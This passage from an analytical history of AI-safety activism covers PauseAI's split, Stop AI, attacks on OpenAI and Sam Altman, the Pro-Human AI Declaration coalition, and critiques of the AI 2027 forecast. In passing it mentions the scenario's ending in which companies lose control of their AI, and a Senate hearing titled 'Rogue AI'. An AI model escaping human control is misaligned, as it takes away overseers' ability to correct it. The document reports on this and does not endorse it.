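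Most of the work is part-time. PauseAI US asks its volunteer local leaders for 5 to 10 hours a week and prefers people who already know something about AI governance. Freeman thought that having spare time helped decide who ends up in charge. In Britain, local groups give a standard talk, visit their members of parliament and arrange transport to protests. The UK branch also schedules conferences close to marches, because people sign up for a talk more readily than for a protest and the organisers can then invite them to both.

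PauseAI US runs its own PauseCon in Washington, with a day of visits to congressional offices. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, written by a participant, describes lobbying lessons, sign-making, and local organisers who recruited at festivals or kept following up with representatives who hadn't replied. Others planned to copy these organisers. The participant arrived with doubts and found the strategy more reasonable than expected, which is encouraging for PauseAI US but comes from someone who was already willing to attend.

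Both organisations restrict what members may do in their name. Transformer reports that PauseAI forbids members to take part in any illegal activity, including the peaceful lawbreaking that climate groups have used. Holly Elmore, the evolutionary biologist who founded PauseAI US, told Goldman that her organisation vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages. Both organisations also stick to one demand, a pause, because da Rui and Fournes think a movement can't rally behind a hedged list of policies.

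### The split

In 2026 Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, emailed supporters to say that the organisation no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. Fournes was a former machine-learning engineer who had led the French chapter. The discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main reasons. Global was willing to condemn harmful actions but not people's characters. It held that personal attacks went against its commitment to nonviolence and would alienate people it hoped to persuade. It also thought that the AI safety community was starting to favour a pause, and that campaigners should make this shift easy.

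Elmore does judge people, by name and in public. When Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at a large grant-making organisation, announced that he would join Anthropic, her comment was "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. A post of hers quoted in the LessWrong discussion argues that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or to defend them, and that there is no right way to deliver this criticism because the people concerned don't want to hear it. One participant summarised her wider case in four parts:

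- humanity is in an emergency;
- people can easily ignore polite criticism;
- an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind;
- calling people out brings in donations and recruits.

Global was trying to win over effective altruists, among others, but she had already told them in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that she no longer thought trying to persuade them was worth her time.

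Global's appeal to nonviolence was the weakest part of its case. Several people in the discussion, including some who disliked Elmore's methods, pointed out that people decide whom to trust by judging character, and that a campaign about AI companies can hardly avoid asking whether their leaders keep promises. Her call for "Nuremberg" trials of AI developers divided them further. Some saw it as a demand for revenge under retroactive laws, while others replied that civilised societies use trials instead of violence. But her four points don't show that shaming people leads to a pause, and one critic doubted that such moral condemnation had worked for animal rights.

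The practical complaint, that people confused PauseAI US with the rest of the network, was stronger. PauseAI US had always been independent of the federation and cooperated with it only informally, yet PauseAI's website listed Elmore alongside the heads of the national chapters. One commenter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK after assuming that the whole network approved of her approach. In an October interview with Shapira, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Elmore gave her organisation's full name and web address so that nobody would mix it up with the other PauseAIs.

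Freeman's warning about unelected spokespeople partly fits this case. Elmore became one for people well outside her own organisation, and Global's only remedy was to disown her publicly. However, both organisations had formal structures. Elmore was the executive director of hers, and Global had a chief executive, a board and a written charter. They lacked a rule between them about who could speak under the name they shared.

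Freeman's case suggests testing whether members can see who made a decision and whether they can replace that person. Global's members could see who had made the decision, but it seems less likely that they could replace that person. Under the charter, local groups seek approval from the people above them, and American volunteers learned of the break from an email.

Money may have contributed as much as organizational structure to the split between PauseAI Global and PauseAI US. One commenter wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to support PauseAI under a ban on funding advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence, and suspected that this had made Global anxious about offending donors. Another thought the dispute was serious if large funders were avoiding Global because of PauseAI US. If they are right, better rules would have made the split more orderly but wouldn't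 have prevented it.

### Other beginnings

Stop AI came out of an earlier quarrel in the same network. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). An early version of PauseAI's website lists Reichstadter as the leader of a volunteer team. The two wanted to break the law peacefully to draw attention to the danger of AI. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." They started Stop AI in 2024.

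Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025, and police arrested three people, including Reichstadter. That September he held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. The press covered it, but Anthropic didn't respond. Stop AI was nearly as hostile to the safety community as to the companies. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes a member jumping on stage at an effective altruism conference to call a speaker a murderer. PauseAI US had already expelled Stop AI's two founders, and by its own account Stop AI removed them as well in 2025. PauseAI Global then disowned PauseAI US. Each time, the people who stayed wanted to distance themselves from someone more confrontational.

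Stop the AI Race grew out of the impatience of its organiser, the filmmaker and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi. He had attended a small one-day PauseAI protest and concluded that it put no pressure on a company. He held the 2025 hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, then organised the marches for a conditional pause. Elmore and MIRI's Nate Soares both spoke at the March 2026 march, despite their disagreement about organisations.

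Pull The Plug borrowed its methods from the climate movement. One of its founders, Frieda Lurken, also co-founded Extinction Rebellion, and the other, Harry Atkinson, used to edit film stories. The group's actions are typically small. Formosa Deportiva describes one in which a handful of members interrupted a London hotel dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. The members, including a 28-year-old bartender who had never done anything like it, unfurled a banner, shouted as staff pushed them out, and posted a video.

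Sneha Revanur, a 15-year-old Californian, started Encode in 2020 as Encode Justice to oppose Proposition 25, a state ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with a system relying on algorithmic risk scores. Voters rejected the measure. The group recruited through schools, later took up the risks of advanced AI, and by 2024 had paid staff and was co-sponsoring a state safety bill. Its first campaign addressed a harm people could already see and had a fixed election date, whereas PauseAI had to recruit members around a danger most people had never heard of.

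Humans in Control, founded in January 2026, is trying to combine the two approaches. It wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US election and, in the long term, to secure an international agreement against building AI that people can't control. It changed executive directors after seven months. Gates's roundup relies largely on what groups report about themselves, so a young group that sounds substantial there may have only a few members and a website.

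### When radicals help moderates

Campaigners often defend confrontational groups by appealing to the radical flank effect, the influence that radicals have on moderates in the same movement. This effect can be positive, when radicals help the moderates, or negative, when the public lumps the two together. PauseAI US expects most of its impact to come from moving the "Overton window", the range of policies that people consider respectable, so that milder safety measures become easier to pass.

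The favourite British example is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group announced that it had failed. But Social Change Lab, which researches protest, credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. Cathy Rogers, who works with the lab, told Transformer that moderate groups then made progress and that policy changed. This is plausible, but energy prices also rose steeply in those months, giving people and ministers another reason to think about insulation.

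A later study by the lab is more informative because it followed the same people over time. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that took no part, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The gain was small, the study had no comparison group that missed the news, and a UN climate summit took place that month.

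Experiments can separate the causes better. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had Americans read about invented animal-rights and climate groups. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic, but not when it only had radical aims. Elmore's dispute with Global is about how to talk to and about people who work in AI. Both want the same pause and both obey the law, so this research has little bearing on it.

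The effect also depends on people being able to tell the groups apart, which is easier with Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil than with PauseAI and PauseAI US. If donors and potential members held Global responsible for Elmore's posts, it was suffering a negative flank effect, and separating the two brands might give both a better chance of a positive one. Da Rui and Fournes do want a division of labour. Following the activist Bill Moyer, they distinguish "rebels", who force an issue onto the agenda, from "change agents", who organise ordinary citizens, and put PauseAI among the latter. They refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence, since Rogers and others think violence can discredit an entire movement.

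### Two violent incidents

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told the police that Kirchner, Stop AI's 27-year-old co-founder, was threatening to go to several of them and murder people. Stop AI said the same day that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group had warned the authorities and AI companies because it feared he would attack OpenAI's staff. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding, although PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024.

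Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people over shots fired at the same house, but they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

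Reporters soon found Moreno-Gama on PauseAI's public Discord server, where he had posted 34 messages in two years. One, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. He had also joined Stop AI's public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told it would, and he stopped posting there several months before the attack. The established link is that he used both groups' open forums, and nobody has shown that either group directed, encouraged or knew of a plan.

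Both groups condemned the attack. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called such acts morally wrong and stressed that a pause could be achieved democratically, since despair might tempt people towards violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of these groups, told Goldman that condemning the attack was not enough. She accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence, but argued that constant talk of imminent extinction could radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose.

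Transformer replied that climate campaigners spent decades warning of catastrophe without setting off a comparable wave of attacks on oil executives. The comparison has some force, though climate change unfolds over generations and some AI campaigners give humanity only a few years. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, thought peaceful organising mattered even more after the attack because it gives people an alternative to violence. She and Weiss-Blatt could both be right, since the same warning might bring thousands of people to a lawful march and push one person towards a crime. Two incidents are too few to show which effect is larger.

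The incidents posed different practical problems. Kirchner's colleagues knew him well, saw him change and had specific grounds for alarm, so they could call the police. Moreno-Gama was a stranger who had written a few ambiguous posts. Suppose a server has 10,000 users, one of whom will attack somebody, and moderators always spot that person but also wrongly suspect 1% of the rest. They would have about 101 suspects and no way to tell which one is dangerous. Reporting all of them would swamp the police and drive away harmless people who are frightened about the future.

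An open group can still ban talk of violence, but Stop AI's experience suggests that a ban may silence a person without changing their mind, and moderators then lose track of them. If someone asks a question like Moreno-Gama's, moderators might be justified in talking to them privately before they leave and keeping a record that moderators of neighbouring groups could consult. The group can vet people before giving them a role, as Elmore says PauseAI US does, so that joining a public chat room doesn't lead straight to access to money, private plans or authority. It can also decide in advance who will call the police about a specific threat, which would matter most if the threat came from a founder whom everyone is used to obeying.

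### Growth, failure and influence

Histories like these are good evidence of how a network grows or breaks down. Dates and documents show that sign-ups jumped after particular news, and that a shared name caused trouble when the people using it disagreed. The histories are much weaker evidence of influence on policy, because no one can observe what would have happened in Britain or America without the network.

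PauseAI UK's best claim of influence shows how hard such claims are to confirm. In August 2025 it published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but so may the reporting in *Time* that broke the story, or private talks between the company and the institute.

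The American lobbying visits come closer to a controlled comparison. Shapira, who volunteers for PauseAI US, recalls a call on which congressional staff flatly refused to consider a treaty and joked about the "face huggers" of the *Alien* films when he raised the Hugging Face break-in. A couple of weeks later, after Coxon's resignation, staff asked how much money the government's AI safety institute should get. Elmore, whose volunteers visited Congress four days after the resignation, noticed the same change. The campaigners and their arguments had stayed much the same, so the news probably caused most of the change, though earlier visits may have prepared the offices to react to it. A fairer test would compare offices that volunteers had visited before September with similar offices that they hadn't.

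## Histories of coalitions

PauseAI Global and PauseAI US fell out so badly that they could no longer share a name, yet people from both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026. Its signature page lists Holly Elmore of PauseAI US under the name "Pause AI", along with PauseAI leaders from Spain, Germany and Australia. Both groups' members could sign because members of a coalition have to agree only on the text they sign.

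### The New Orleans meeting

The Future of Life Institute held several workshops to draft the declaration, then brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026 to approve it. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), no guest knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Church leaders sat next to union representatives, and progressives who had once recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president met allies of Donald Trump. Guests could repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. The secrecy meant that nobody had to explain to their supporters beforehand why they were meeting political opponents.

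Guests told Nguyen that Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had invited them. He invited nobody from the big AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures programme, said this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate views dominate earlier events through size and funding. The attendee list on the event's page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* does include the heads of two small firms that sell AI, Conjecture and Servitium AI.

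At the New Orleans gathering, even the least popular position won the approval of 94% of those present. The institute had chosen the guests and smaller groups had already worked on the text, which makes the high approval less surprising. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, describes the gathering as a ratification. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, remembered quick agreement on three points: AI alone should not run lethal weapons, companies should not exploit children's emotional attachment, and AI should not become a legal person. The published text includes the second and third points, but on weapons it rules out only AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

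The institute published the declaration on 4 March. It has 33 principles under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Some news reports, including one in Dawn, counted 34, probably because the New Orleans version listed the same rule about corporate honesty twice.

### Who signed and who didn't

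NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* reported that more than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its launch. By May the list had more than 200 entries, but the total means little because the list includes a travel guide, a photographer's business and a river club, and several names appear twice.

The unions are the signatories with the most members. The American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors, both signed. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, did not sign. The institute first named it as a signatory, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. Unions could point to principles on sharing AI's economic benefits and on democratic consent to changes in work.

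Faith groups include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and Faith Matters, whose director also works with Latter-day Saints on AI. Any of them could have proposed the principle that AI should not supplant families and faith communities. Parents' groups such as Parents RISE! and David's Legacy Foundation had reason to care most about the rules on chatbots and children. The safety groups include ControlAI, Encode, PauseAI and the French Center for AI Safety. The text addresses their concerns with a ban on superintelligence but never mentions human extinction. That omission was probably wise, because the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships, in research by the Seismic Foundation, another signatory (reported in the Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

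The coalition is less politically balanced than its famous names suggest. The left supplied established campaigning organisations, including Public Citizen, Common Cause and Progressive Democrats of America. Apart from the Institute for Family Studies and some religious bodies, the right supplied mostly individuals, above all the broadcasters Bannon and Glenn Beck. Bannon and Beck can reach a large audience, but their signatures don't commit an organisation's staff or money. Two people from the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, went to New Orleans, but neither the foundation nor any sitting member of Congress was among the signatories in May. Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders were all fighting for the same thing. The first three signed, but Sanders isn't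 on the list.

Several other organisations sent people to New Orleans but did not sign, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Two safety organisations, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI, also sent people without signing, although some of their staff signed as individuals. This may only reflect internal rules about joint statements.

The absence of the AI ethics institutes looks more significant. In 2025 the AI Now Institute published a separate coalition statement, which the Distributed AI Research Institute and Data & Society joined, but none of the three is on the declaration's list of signatories. The declaration has no principle on discrimination or policing, which are central to their work. It also omits electricity, water and data centres, the issues that have brought many local campaigners into AI politics. A few signatories have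 ties to both coalitions. Demand Progress Education Fund and the Economic Security Project signed both documents, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, endorsed the declaration in her own name. Demand Progress, which sent its AI policy adviser to New Orleans, holds that everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reasons.

### Breadth and precision

The Future of Life Institute drew up 23 AI principles at its Asilomar conference in January 2017. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported them, and people from Google, Apple and Intel also took part. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of attendees agreed with it. One principle was that development teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". It was not binding, but many of the people who could have acted on it attended the conference.

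Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, told Nguyen that the 2026 declaration was not an attempt to redo Asilomar. Former colleagues now ran companies that were racing each other, and he thought the US government, the only body that could restrain them, was backing them instead. The New Orleans guests were therefore asking the government to bind people who weren't there. They didn't have to soften their demands to keep companies on board, but they left without a promise from any company.

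Two campaigns in autumn 2025 each collected signatures for a single demand. On 22 September, during the United Nations General Assembly, the French Center for AI Safety, the think tank The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people signed, including some who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Its supporters included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

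The four documents differ most clearly in what they demand on the most dangerous systems.

| Document | Central wording | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Superintelligence "should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" | Good intentions among developers |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Governments should reach an "international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 | An enforceable agreement, wherever governments drew the lines |
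| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in | A ban, which scientists and the public could later end |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | A ban until there is "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in | Nearly the same, with a slightly easier test for ending the ban |

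The Asilomar wording is so loose that a company could claim to follow it while building superintelligence as fast as possible. The red lines call sets an exact deadline, now less than four weeks away, so anyone will be able to tell whether governments met it. But its organisers gave only examples of what the lines might forbid and left the decision to governments, so people who disagreed about autonomous weapons or mass surveillance could still sign.

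The last two documents differ by one word. The March condition, that superintelligence "can" be built safely, requires only that a safe method exist. The October condition, that it "will" be, also requires developers to use that method. A company that knew how to build it safely but cut corners could meet the March condition and fail the October one. The change may be a drafting accident, but a lawyer for an AI company would notice it. Neither document specifies who would measure the scientific consensus or what counts as public buy-in, which might mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress.

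Long lists of principles lose more supporters than short ones. Suppose that 98% of the people invited to sign could accept any given principle, and that their objections to different principles are unrelated. A single demand would keep 98% of them, while a list of 33 would keep about 51% (0.98³³). In reality, someone who dislikes one form of regulation tends to dislike others, so the loss would be smaller. But organisers who want both a long list and many signatures still have to make signing easier.

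Coalitions can ask signatories for less than full agreement. The New Orleans version described signatories as agreeing "with the spirit" of the principles. The published page doesn't include that phrase, but it has a note from the Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, that the provisions on liability and competition will need elaboration.

The partners also used vague wording to accommodate their disagreements. The declaration opposes AI monopolies that "concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship". A progressive can read this as a reason to break up Google, while a free-market conservative can read it as accepting monopolies that innovate. The principle that AI's benefits should be "shared broadly" doesn't mention taxes, wages or public ownership. The partners could be much more specific where they already agreed, as in the demand for criminal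 penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children.

Precise demands can also attract a wide range of people. The superintelligence statement is only about 30 words long, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported 50,000 signatures, but these came from individuals. A teachers' union or a church is easier to recruit with a text that includes something its members already want, and only a long list can include something for all such organisations at once. The declaration was somewhat less precise, but it won the support of organisations that can, in principle, lobby and turn out their members.

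### After the signatures

A petition site called *Pro Human Declaration* set out to get one million people to back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* before the text went to policymakers and company executives. Ekō, the campaign group behind the site, has 23 million members worldwide by its own count, and its director had been in New Orleans. The petition reduces the declaration's 33 principles to five theme headings, which petitioners endorse by name. Its appeal for signatures is also much more partisan than the declaration, attacking "tech billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" and accusing them of infiltrating government. A later version adds rising energy and healthcare bills, which the declaration doesn't mention. Such language may suit Ekō's members, but some of the declaration's conservative signatories might not have agreed to it.

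The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a more permanent body, followed on 15 September 2026. It shares some people and its main slogan with the declaration but has a separate membership. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes the members as working in technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building. The description doesn't mention unions and churches, which were prominent in March, though some may come under movement-building. Members include the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital and the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which are closer to the professional policy world than to churches.

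Its five co-founders are Aguirre; Frank McCourt, the property billionaire who founded Project Liberty; Tomicah Tillemann and Lara Galinsky, who both came from Project Liberty and now run the coalition; and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact. The website of the Pro-Human AI Coalition lists five areas of work:

- coordinating policy across American states, the federal government and other countries;
- designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair";
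- helping countries other than the United States and China to work together;
- finding messages that move people from concern to action;
- creating demand for better AI products.

The steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, Ergo Impact, the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network and Mila, the Quebec research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio. McCourt has pledged $500 million to Project Liberty, and the Future of Life Institute and Omidyar Network both make grants. These three are the most likely funders, though a seat on the committee doesn't prove that a member funds the coalition. McCourt's involvement also raises a question of independence unrelated to the big AI companies. Project Liberty develops technology meant to give people control of their data, so a coalition that designs AI systems and promotes alternatives could help products in which one of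 its founders has a stake.

Cases of either group of organisations acting together on a named bill are hard to find. In the closest case, one signatory acted alone. Spitfire News reports that members of Humans First went to the office of the speaker of Florida's House of Representatives to demand a vote on the state's AI Bill of Rights. The bill would, among other things, have stopped children from opening accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's permission. It had passed the Senate, but the speaker refused to hold a vote.

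Child protection is among the declaration's most popular themes, but the Florida bill shows how hard it is for a coalition to turn that theme into law. The bill's opponents included people who object to age checks and digital identity documents. Someone could sign the declaration for its principles on privacy and liberty and oppose the bill for the same reasons. Smaller alliances may be better suited to passing such laws. The Young People's Alliance, another signatory, leads a separate cross-party coalition that works only on human-like AI companions.

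Humans First also found it hard to be a cross-party organisation. In March it held a meeting in a New York church hall, where Allen was one of the speakers. The organisers included Jeremy Ornstein, once prominent in the anti-Trump climate group Sunrise Movement. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The declaration has lasted longer, probably because conservatives and progressives who sign it don't have to share a leader or a budget.

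### Spontaneous or arranged

Critics can answer that one well-funded institute arranged the "growing movement of ordinary Americans" described in Hardin's press release. The Future of Life Institute issued the invitations, hosted the meeting, wrote the preamble, published the result, paid for a poll about it and was already running a large advertising campaign on the same theme. Of the roughly 100 people on the event's attendee list, 12 worked for the institute and one for a union body. About 20 of the individual endorsers are the institute's staff or co-founders. The institute is also the largest single funder of PauseAI, whose signature is therefore weak evidence of independent support. Ornstein, who helped to organise the Humans First meeting, was listed at New Orleans as working on "movement strategy" for the Center for AI Safety. David Sacks, then one of the White House's leading voices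 on AI, called Humans First "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

The organisers and their guests have several replies. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union had written its own guardrails for AI in schools and had been "on parallel tracks" with the institute without knowing it. She helped draft the declaration but couldn't attend the meeting. Allen told the other guests that people could inspire a pro-human movement but not engineer one, and told Nguyen that no amount of money or media would create it. Javorsky pointed to how quickly the guests agreed and to the poll, which she thought showed that the principles appealed to real people as well as activists.

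The poll is the weakest of these replies. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69% of 1,004 likely voters, choosing between pairs of opposing statements, wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone had proved it safe. Voters can prefer one of two statements without belonging to any movement, and the sponsor had an interest in the answer.

Weingarten's reply is much better. Her union has its own members, dues and political contacts, and it could leave without losing anything it needs from the institute. Somebody also has to pay for the hotel, and Marwell and Oliver would expect that to be someone rich and committed. A wealthy convener therefore doesn't prove that the other signatories are insincere.

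The convener's influence is clearest in the demand for a ban on superintelligence. The declaration repeats both conditions from the institute's October statement almost word for word, and none of the unions or churches is known for campaigning on the subject before. They may have come to believe in the ban, or accepted it in return for the principles on children and jobs. If a union spent its own money lobbying for the ban, that would be much better evidence of conviction than signing the declaration.

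## Histories of think tanks and what their publications did to debate

The AI Futures Project has seven staff and no members. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a story about the next few years of AI development, and in May Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer he had read it. A union can bring its members into a coalition and a volunteer network can put people on the street, but a small think tank depends on somebody reading or hearing its work. The organisations below have looked for an audience in four ways, and the last two organisations share an approach.

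| Organisation | Beginnings | People | Main method | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, United States | 2024, by a former OpenAI researcher | Seven staff | Scenarios and forecasts | Officials, AI researchers, general readers |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, London | 2018, by the Nuffield Foundation, a charity | Professional researchers and policy staff | Research on public attitudes | British and EU policymakers |
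| Centre for Future Generations, Brussels | Early 2020s, under a slightly different name | Professional analysts | Foresight | EU officials |
| Existential Risk Observatory, Amsterdam | 2021, by the engineer Otto Barten | A handful of people, some of them volunteers | Debates and newspaper articles | The public and politicians |
| London Futurists | 2008, by the technologist David Wood | Volunteers | Talks and a podcast | Anyone interested |

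### How the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly anticipated American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024, partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He founded the AI Futures Project to produce a sequel to the forecast, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025).

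His co-writers were Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, Thomas Larsen, who had worked at MIRI, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in AI chips. Alexander rewrote their drafts as a volunteer to make them more entertaining. The project's first operations chief, Jonas Vollmer, also worked for an investment fund with an early stake in Anthropic, so the team had closer ties to the AI companies than its founder's resignation suggests. Vollmer is no longer on the AI Futures Project's staff list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and one wealthy individual provide most of the project's money.

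Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI 2027* how they wrote its story, starting from trends in computing power, AI abilities and company revenue, with separate estimates from the forecasting firm FutureSearch. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. In the first ending they finished, companies and countries race ahead and lose control of their AI. They also wanted a more hopeful ending, so they wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises, in which the leading company slows down.

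They also ran four-hour war games with 8 to 14 players each. Players have included researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. Each game opens in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few with a world war. The games can reveal moves that the writers had not thought of, but they can't show whether such an AI will arrive by 2027, because every game starts with one already built.

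Outside readers then commented on drafts. The project's counts of games and commenters vary. Its main page gives about 25 games and more than 100 commenters. The scenario's About page gives "more than a dozen" games in one place and over 30 in another, along with hundreds of reviewers. The named reviewers include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who recommended the scenario, and the neuroscientist Gary Marcus, who later called it a work of fiction. The team offered readers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. It also accepted bets, including one for $100 with the sceptic Diego Basch on whether superhuman coders would exist by the end of 2028.

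### Who read it

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025), almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Team members spoke at Harvard and OpenAI, and Kokotajlo appeared on Glenn Beck's show, which reaches conservatives who seldom hear from AI researchers.

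Vance is the best-known official to have read the scenario, but he may not have drawn the lesson its writers hoped for. Ross Douthat asked him in an interview whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. The blogger SE Gyges, in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, concluded that the scenario had failed to make Vance take a pause seriously because its thriller plot about China overshadowed its warning about safety. A commenter replied that Washington had seen new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so it was a success that a vice president didn't dismiss a pause outright. The commenter has the better argument about how unusual Vance's answer was, but neither could know what Vance would have said if he hadn't read the scenario.

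On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028, as he records in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. The heads of METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models, were also witnesses at the hearing, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee titled *Rogue AI* (2026). At a New York City Council hearing in October, Kokotajlo called for more transparency and slower development, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

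The writers said they wanted to start a broad conversation, but they expected the public to pay little attention. They predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, and defended the figure by noting that only 1% had recently named climate change.

### What critics found in the model

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms pointed out that nobody associated with the scenario seemed to expect events to move as fast as it depicted. The mismatch arose because the scenario was written one step at a time. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each had an independent 30% chance of delaying AI, a writer who always chose the most likely next event would leave out all three, even though the chance of at least one such delay would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The AI 2027 team accepted this point. It had considered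 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but its median forecasts, the dates by which it gave AGI even odds of arriving, were somewhat later. Many readers had missed this difference, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the website to explain it.

A more technical criticism concerned the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. One version of the model started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and assumed that each further doubling took 10% less time than the last. The doubling times of 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.645 months and so on add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting value.

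With these numbers, the first ten doublings take about 29 months and lengthen the horizon from 15 minutes to 256 hours, or about six weeks of work. An AI that started with a horizon a billion times shorter would need about 30 more doublings, which would add only 15 months. Peter Johnson, a critic on Reddit, complained that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years.

The team admitted that it had built this curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way, but said the curve was only meant to describe recent AI and that a second method had influenced its views more. That method estimated how long AI would take to get from passing tests to doing a programmer's real job. This reply addresses the objection about the sloth, but the curve still gave the starting evidence too little influence on the result.

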